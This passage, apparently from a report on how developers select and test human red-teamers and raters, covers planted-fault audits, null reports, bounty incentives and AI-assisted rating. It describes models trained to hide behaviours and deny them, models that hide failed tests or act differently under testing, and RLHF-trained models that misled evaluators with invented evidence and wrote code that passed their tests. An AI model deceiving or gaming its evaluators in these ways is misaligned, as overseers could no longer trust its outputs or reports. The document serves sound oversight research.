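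None of the 22 practitioners in the interview study had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming language models. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a practitioner argues that experts from different fields need to supply problems and starting examples, especially where a team has no experience.

These studies describe what practitioners do and want, but they don't measure how many more faults an expert would find than a lay person. A developer could test this by giving experts and lay people the same model and number of hours, then counting the confirmed faults that only one group found. Lay testers may be better at finding some kinds of fault, because an ordinary user might ask a confused question that wouldn't occur to a specialist and get a dangerous answer.

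### Planting faults in models

Counts of the faults testers find, and overlaps between their findings, don't reveal faults that every tester missed. A developer can measure those misses directly by training a fault into a copy of a model and seeing who finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 such models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and is trained not to admit it when asked.

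The tests used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than people. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after each investigation. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best extra tool.

How the behaviour was planted made a large difference. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of investigations of one group of document-trained models. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared in the hardest group. A developer that used only document-trained models could greatly overestimate its testers' skill.

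The choice of fault can also reverse a ranking. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations and excessive deference to users in 17. When the researchers also gave it summaries of conversations from an automated auditing tool, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 and the deference in 41. Two human testers might differ in the same way, so the developer should plant several kinds of fault and report the results for each.

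Briand and colleagues mention an older objection from software engineering that planted faults tend to be much easier to find than natural ones. A tester who finds 80% of planted faults may therefore find a far smaller share of the natural ones. The developer could make the test more realistic by reusing faults that users discovered in earlier models. It should also keep some copies free of planted faults, to catch testers who raise false alarms.

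Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so a developer could use them to test human candidates. But candidates could look up the 14 behaviours beforehand, and would then only need to work out which one a model had. Privately made models would be a better test.

### When a tester finds nothing

A report of no problems, or null report, is only as informative as the search behind it. Kaur works out how much such a report should change the developer's opinion:

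odds of a fault afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

Here q1 is the chance that the tester reports the fault in a model that has it, and q0 is the chance that they report it in a model that doesn't. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model hides failed tests. If q1 is 90% and q0 is zero, a report that doesn't mention this fault should lower the developer's estimate to 9%. If q1 is 30% and q0 is still zero, the estimate should fall only to 41%.

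A high success rate does not by itself make a null report strong evidence of safety. In one of Kaur's examples, a search reports a fault in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. A null report then lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third, because the search would probably have reported a fault in either kind of model.

To estimate q1, the developer needs a model that definitely has the fault, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. Measuring a person's skill takes many controls. Even if a tester finds the fault in nine out of ten, the 95% interval for their long-run rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Their rate could also be lower on the real model if that model behaves differently when it detects a test.

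The chemist who rated the help from Anthropic's model at 0 had in effect reported finding nothing. If the same chemist had first tested a model known to give such help, Anthropic would have known better how much to trust that rating.

A report of no failures can look stronger than it is when the tester sent many messages. A red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the model's last reply, has made only one attempt. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, and counts another only if the procedure restarts independently, for example when a different person starts again without the first person's notes.

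When n independent trials all find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another trial would find something is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When no test finds a fault, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another similar test would find one is 0.57% after 520 separate test prompts, but 45% after five campaigns. Five skilled people could therefore all miss a fault that a sixth would have had a good chance of finding. The limit applies only to searches like the ones they made, so it doesn't cover kinds of fault that none of them looked for.

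### Bounties and leaderboards

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for each fault they report, and usually pay more for serious ones. Lin and colleagues modelled their severity points on such programmes, with 8 points for a critical weakness and 1 for a minor one. Testers can still score more by repeating easy finds. If a tester can produce a minor variation on a known fault every half hour, ten hours of work earn 20 points, compared with 8 for spending the same time on one new critical fault.

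A leaderboard that counts reports also rewards testers for submitting many variations of the same fault, and it gives no extra points for severity. The developer can instead group these variations and pay for each group once. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated system partly on how much its findings differ from known examples and how many categories of threat they cover. Both measures would also work for people, although a tester could raise a novelty score by reporting strange but unimportant faults.

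Many programmes pay only the first person to report a fault, so testers have no reason to submit one that somebody else has already claimed. This removes the overlap between reports that capture-recapture depends on. If faults are published while testing continues, testers can copy each other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total number of faults too low.

Bounties also produce almost no null reports, since people who find nothing have no reason to write in. The developer doesn't learn how many people searched or for how long. When choosing red-teamers, it is better to pay candidates for a fixed number of hours and have each keep a private log of everything they find. Lin and colleagues paid their testers a flat $2,000, so nobody earned more by submitting easy findings.

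### A scoring sheet

In this example, two candidates each spend 20 hours on the same ordinary model, then an hour on each of 20 test models. Fifteen of the test models contain one planted fault each, five of each kind, and the other five contain none. The candidates also rate the severity of 20 old reports twice, several weeks apart.

| Measure | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the ordinary model | 45 | 12 |
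| Distinct confirmed faults | 10 | 8 |
| Distinct confirmed faults per hour | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Planted faults found: invented citations | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Planted faults found: false claims about tests | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Planted faults found: unsafe laboratory advice | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms on models without planted faults | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Severity ratings repeated | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
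| Null reports that explain the search fully | 2 of 8 | 5 of 5 |

A filed 45 reports to B's 12 and would lead a leaderboard that counted reports, but most of A's are repeats or unconfirmed. The difference in confirmed faults, 10 against 8, could easily be luck. The planted faults are more revealing, because they show that A is very good at finding invented citations but finds almost nothing else. B found 10 of the 15 planted faults and A found 6. That difference is too small to prove that B is better overall, but it gives the developer a reason to retest A on the two weak areas.

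To grade a null report, the developer can check whether it names the faults the tester looked for, describes each attempt and the time spent on it, and lists what the tester left untried. It should be detailed enough for someone else to continue the search. A polished report can still describe a poor search, so the developer should also check how many planted faults of the same kind the tester found. Tester A missed all five planted examples of unsafe laboratory advice, so the developer would learn very little from a report by A that found none.

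## Combining the measures and re-testing raters at work

Testers A and B each did better on some lines of their scoring sheet. Candidates for rating jobs produce equally mixed results, so a developer needs an order for the tests and a way to settle conflicts between them. The order depends partly on how hard the tests are to prepare and replace. Known-answer items take specialists' time to prepare and lose value once people have seen them, so it makes sense to save them for candidates who at least make the same choices when retested.

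### The tests in order

The table assumes 100 applicants and 15 minutes for each comparison of two short research plans.

| Step | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot the task | 10 people compare 20 pairs twice: 100 hours | Find out whether people can repeat their choices at all |
| Invite widely | 100 applicants spend an hour each on reasoning tests and a work sample: 100 hours | Choose 40 candidates, a few of them at random |
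| Hide repeats | 40 candidates compare 20 pairs twice: 400 hours | Reject people who often contradict themselves |
| Plant items | About 30 remaining candidates compare 30 pairs: 225 hours, plus preparation | Reject people who are often wrong |
| Compare peers | A day or two of analysis, with no new ratings | Find people whose results need explaining |
| Examine reasons | About an hour of a specialist's time per person | Settle the conflicting cases |

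The hidden repeats cost the most and are a fairly weak filter. Rejecting everyone who repeats fewer than 10 of 20 choices removes about a third of the candidates who are right on 60% of pairs, and 3% of those who are right on 80%. But hidden repeats test people on the real task, whereas planted items only resemble it, and they also supply the ratings for the peer comparison. A developer with less money could repeat fewer pairs and reject only the least consistent candidates.

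The developer compares candidates with their peers late in the process and rejects nobody on the basis of that comparison alone. A candidate who disagrees with everyone may be the worst judge in the group or the best, and by this stage the developer has other results that help to tell which.

### A pool of 40 candidates

Suppose 10 of the 40 candidates are skilled, meaning they are right on 80% of pairs, and the other 30 are right on 60%. By the earlier calculation, a 30-item test with a pass mark of 22 passes 87% of the skilled candidates and 9% of the unskilled ones, so it admits about 9 skilled people and 3 unskilled ones. A quarter of the new panel is therefore unskilled, even though the test rejected nine out of ten unskilled candidates, because they outnumbered the skilled candidates three to one.

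| Tests | Skilled people admitted | Unskilled people admitted | Unskilled share of the panel | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-item test | 8.7 | 2.7 | 24% | 1,200 |
| Hidden repeats, then one 30-item test | 8.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 2,485 |
| One 60-item test | 9.6 | 1.2 | 11% | 2,400 |
| Two 30-item tests in turn | 7.6 | 0.2 | 3% | 1,542 |

A second test with new items takes little extra testing because only the 11 or so people who passed the first one take it. It removes nearly all the remaining unskilled people but also rejects one more skilled person. A developer that is short of raters might prefer the single 60-item test, which keeps almost all the skilled candidates.

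These figures assume that unskilled people pass by luck, independently on each test. Suppose instead that three of the 30 always choose the longer plan, and that the longer plan is better in 24 of the 30 pairs on both tests. They score 24 each time and always pass. The final panel then has about 3 unskilled members out of 11, and more tests of the same kind would not remove them. The second test should therefore use a different kind of item, with the longer plan better in only half of the pairs.

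### When the measures conflict

| Results | What they may mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, but disagrees with the panel | A steady bias, or a lone expert | Repeat some pairs with the lengths reversed, then ask for reasons |
| Agrees with the panel, but fails planted items | A habit or chatbot that much of the panel shares, or a wrong answer key | Recheck the key and ask the candidate to explain some answers aloud |
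| Passes planted items, but can't repeat choices on real ones | The planted items are too easy, or the real pairs are too close to call | See whether other good candidates also change their minds on those pairs |
| Passes planted items, but disagrees with the panel | The panel is missing something, or the candidate can spot only the kinds of fault that the developer planted | Plant other kinds of fault and ask for reasons |
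| Predicts the panel's votes, but fails planted items | Knows the colleagues better than the subject | Don't rely on this person's ratings |
| Accurate alone, but not with an AI assistant | Trusts the assistant too much | Score the assistant's mistakes separately |

To examine a candidate's reasons, the developer can pick five pairs on which the candidate disagreed with the panel and ask the candidate which fact mattered most in each. It should ask two people from the majority the same question and shuffle the answers, so that the specialist who checks them doesn't know which are the candidate's. The specialist should check facts, such as whether a sample is large enough, and ignore how well anyone argues.

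If the candidate's facts are correct in four of the five cases and the majority overlooked them, the candidate is probably a better judge than the agreement rate suggests. If both sides have their facts right, the disagreement is probably about values.

### Testing people with the AI they will use

A candidate who passes these tests can judge well alone. But raters may work with an AI assistant, or see a model's answer before they form their own, so the developer should test them under those conditions too.

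Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with people who checked facts for Google DeepMind. The raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot were accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with labels from specially trained fact-checkers. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

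The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. Using the raters' majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. A developer that divides work this way should select raters by their accuracy on items where its AI is unsure, because their accuracy on the rest no longer matters.

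The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the hard sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A bonus for accuracy didn't solve this. The combined system, which used quotations and majority votes, reached 91.3% accuracy, though practice may explain some of the improvement, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

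Knowing that a model is usually right can also affect how people check it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was correct most of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions from the model.

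GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the model's suggestions and 74% without, so they would have done slightly better by copying its answers. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts thought only 39% of the model's suggestions on those questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

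Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the early sandwiching experiment to see why the model's help had improved people's results. On factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right, and those who sent none did best. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. Somebody who knows 40% of the answers and copies a model that is right on 60% of the rest scores 76% without catching any of its mistakes. But harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy.

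Overall accuracy with an assistant can therefore favour the wrong candidate. If the assistant is right on 85% of items, a candidate who always copies it scores 85%. A candidate who catches half of its mistakes but wrongly rejects 10% of its correct answers scores 84%. The copier adds nothing to the assistant's work, which the developer can see by looking only at the items the assistant got wrong.

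A realistic test contains few items that the assistant gets wrong. At an error rate of 15%, the developer needs about 133 items to get 20 mistakes. The developer could instead make the assistant wrong on half of the items, but candidates might notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. A short test with many mistakes is probably adequate for screening, as long as the developer also tracks how many of the assistant's ordinary mistakes people catch on the job.

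### When the outputs become more persuasive

A rater's accuracy can fall because the model has changed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. They earned $3 for each correct judgment and $1.50 for each wrong one.

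RLHF made the models' answers more convincing but hardly more accurate. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one kind of training and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. Among ten students who checked code, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

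The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the effect may be larger or smaller with current models and specialist raters. But an error rate of 58.5% on two-option questions is worse than guessing. Peer comparison works only if raters are right more than half the time, so it would have tended to favour the evaluators whom the model misled most. Testing the same people on the earlier model would not have revealed this problem. The developer should re-test its raters on outputs from each new version before using their ratings to train it further.

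Another experiment suggests why long outputs can be convincing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policy. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and moved people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

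The listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Knowledge of the issue reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders only slightly, from 7.0 points for listeners at the 25th percentile of knowledge to 5.4 points for those at the 75th. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, which would be too late for a developer that uses ratings immediately.

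Hackenburg and colleagues studied members of the public discussing their opinions, and a specialist with time to check sources may be much harder to mislead. Still, raters could easily mistake the number of points in a long output for their quality, so the developer can randomly choose a few claims from each output and ask raters to check those thoroughly. The developer should be equally careful when a candidate defends an unusual rating, because a specialist may find ten plausible reasons more persuasive than a single true one.

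### Whether unaided skill predicts assisted skill

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured how AI predictions affected 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays. Some radiologists improved and others got worse. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, familiarity with AI tools nor accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit.

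The researchers measured radiologists' unaided accuracy and their benefit from AI on separate patients. If they had used the same patients for both, radiologists who were unlucky on the unaided readings would have seemed to benefit from AI, because their luck would probably have been better the next time anyway. When the researchers deliberately used the same patients, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add 0.36 points of benefit. A developer that wants to know which raters an assistant helps should also measure unaided accuracy and benefit on separate items.

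Unaided tests can still be useful despite these results. If the benefit from AI is unrelated to unaided skill, the best people without AI will mostly remain the best with it. On a 100-point error scale, the middle half of radiologists' unaided errors spanned about 2 points, while the middle half of their benefits from AI spanned only 0.8 points. If the two were unrelated, radiologists' errors with and without AI would correlate at roughly 0.9. That estimate ignores measurement error, and the correlation would be lower in a job where AI makes a bigger difference.

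In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann studied 667 people solving reasoning problems and found that the ability to solve problems alone was distinct from the ability to solve them with AI. People with high ability still did best overall, but weaker people gained the most from AI. People who were good at inferring what others know did better with AI, but not when working alone. A review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, also found that less experienced readers often gained more from AI, but many of its subgroups contained only one reader.

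The type of work matters too. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a regularly updated analysis of many experiments, reports that AI improved people's performance most when the AI alone was better than the people alone. Crowd workers benefited less than other participants, so experiments on them may understate how much specialists would gain.

The same analysis links AI explanations with larger improvements, whereas Jain and colleagues found that explanations with verdicts led raters to accept mistakes. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that helps when the AI is right and misleads when it is wrong will raise average accuracy if the AI is usually right. But an overseer's job is to catch the mistakes, so the developer should first select people on unaided skill and then check how they handle a wrong explanation.

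### Drift and fatigue

Test results go out of date as raters gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Some weaker raters may have left the pool, but practice probably explains much of the improvement. Developers should therefore re-test the assistant whenever they re-test the raters.

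Regular use of AI may also weaken unaided skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, people who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who spent more of their practice time working without AI gained more skill. People who like working alone may also learn faster, so this study is weaker evidence that AI use itself affects learning.

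Fractions and puzzles are very different from specialist review, and neither study followed people through months of work. But giving raters some unaided items every week takes little time. It keeps them in practice and shows whether they could still judge items if the assistant failed.

A developer can monitor raters by mixing known-answer items into their normal work. Suppose it flags anyone who gets fewer than 35 of their last 50 known-answer items right. A rater who is still right 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of being flagged, and one who has slipped to 60% has about a 90% chance. Checking many raters repeatedly will produce some false alarms, so a low score should lead to a new test rather than dismissal.

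Re-testing raters with planted items is slow on difficult tasks. If one item in ten has a known answer, a rater has to judge 500 items to be tested on 50. At 45 minutes each, that takes 375 hours, or more than nine full-time weeks. The developer could plant more known-answer items just after a new model or assistant arrives, when raters' accuracy is most likely to fall suddenly.

Testing for fatigue requires a different comparison, between accuracy at the start and end of a session. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with reasonable confidence takes about 290 known-answer items at each end. No specialist will judge that many, but ten specialists can each judge 30 at each end. The pooled result can show whether sessions are too long, but not who tires fastest. If sessions are too long, the developer should shorten them before judging anyone's late-session mistakes.

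### Raters who use AI secretly

If four raters paste the same plans into the same chatbot, the developer is paying four people for what is really one opinion. Comparing raters' answers with a chatbot's may miss people who only adjust their views after consulting it, so the developer can also have each rater do some items under supervision. A rater who gets 85% of 30 items right at home but 60% of 30 similar items in a supervised session probably had help at home.

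Requiring raters to declare their use of AI may reduce how much they benefit from it. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time, more often than any of them were alone. All the workers improved, but they improved less when others could see how much they relied on the AI. This visibility prevented about a quarter of the workers who would otherwise have outperformed the AI with its help from doing so.

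Raters who fear looking lazy might therefore ignore good advice or hide where they got it. If the developer allows AI, it can give all raters the same assistant, log its use automatically, and promise not to cut anyone's pay for using it. When judgments must be independent, the developer should say so clearly and collect them before raters can use the assistant.

### Paying and promoting raters

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, describe how they selected and trained people to correct AI-written video captions. More than 600 people applied and took several exams on camera work and other visual details. About 20 became captioners, and about 8 of those became reviewers. New annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, and this training cost more than any other part of the project.

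A captioner earns $30 for a set of ten videos with 50 captions. The project deducts $5, $10 or $15 if accuracy on any task falls to 70%, 50% or 30%, and adds $5 if every task reaches 90%. Captioners who keep their accuracy between 80% and 90% for three sets in a row and finish at least one set a day can become reviewers.

Reviewers check and correct the captioners' work. A reviewer earns $15 for a set where every task is at least 90% accurate, and up to $35 for a set with accuracy of 30% or less. The higher rate pays for the extra work of correcting a bad set, but also gives the reviewer a reason to report errors that aren't there. Captioners can appeal, and managers audit reviewers at random. A reviewer who makes major mistakes has to redo the batch, and is suspended after three such incidents.

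The review stage seems valuable. A model trained on reviewed corrections identified the better of two captions 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for one trained on corrections from before the review. Cen and colleagues didn't test the same process without bonuses and penalties, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether they helped.

The scheme suits video captions because people can settle most disputes by watching the clip again. It would be riskier for research plans. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that a plan is flawed but thinks there is an 80% chance that the reviewer will like it. If the reviewer decides what counts as accurate, the rater will probably lose money by calling the plan flawed. Raters would learn to predict the reviewer's opinion, and those who did it best would become the next reviewers.

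For such tasks, the developer could pay a flat rate for ordinary items and base bonuses on planted ones. It could also reward raters when a specialist later confirms that their objection is correct and important. Rewarding every correct objection would lead raters to raise trivial ones. Payment can't replace selecting good raters, though. Wen and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both paid people for accuracy, but participants still accepted convincing mistakes.

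### Keeping useful dissent on the panel

Choosing raters for their agreement has a similar effect to paying them for it. In the earlier hypothetical panel of ten, a developer that kept the six reviewers who agreed most would keep the six who always chose the longer plan, and their majority would be right 60% of the time. The majority of any three of the four dropped reviewers would be right about 90% of the time, since each is right on 80% of pairs and they make their mistakes independently.

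Even without a bias this obvious, the most accurate candidate isn't always the best addition to a panel. Suppose a panel's majority gets 12 of 60 planted items wrong. Candidate X is right on 80% of the 60 items but on only one of those 12. Candidate Y is right on 75% of the 60 and on seven of the 12. Y can correct more of the panel's mistakes, since nearly all the items X gets right are ones the panel already gets right. Twelve items are too few to be sure of this, so the developer should check whether Y also does well on the panel's mistakes in another set of planted items.

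Adding Y won't help much if the developer only counts votes, because the other raters will usually outvote Y. So when one rater gives a specific objection that somebody can check, such as a withdrawn dataset or a missing control group, a specialist should check it before the majority's answer becomes final.
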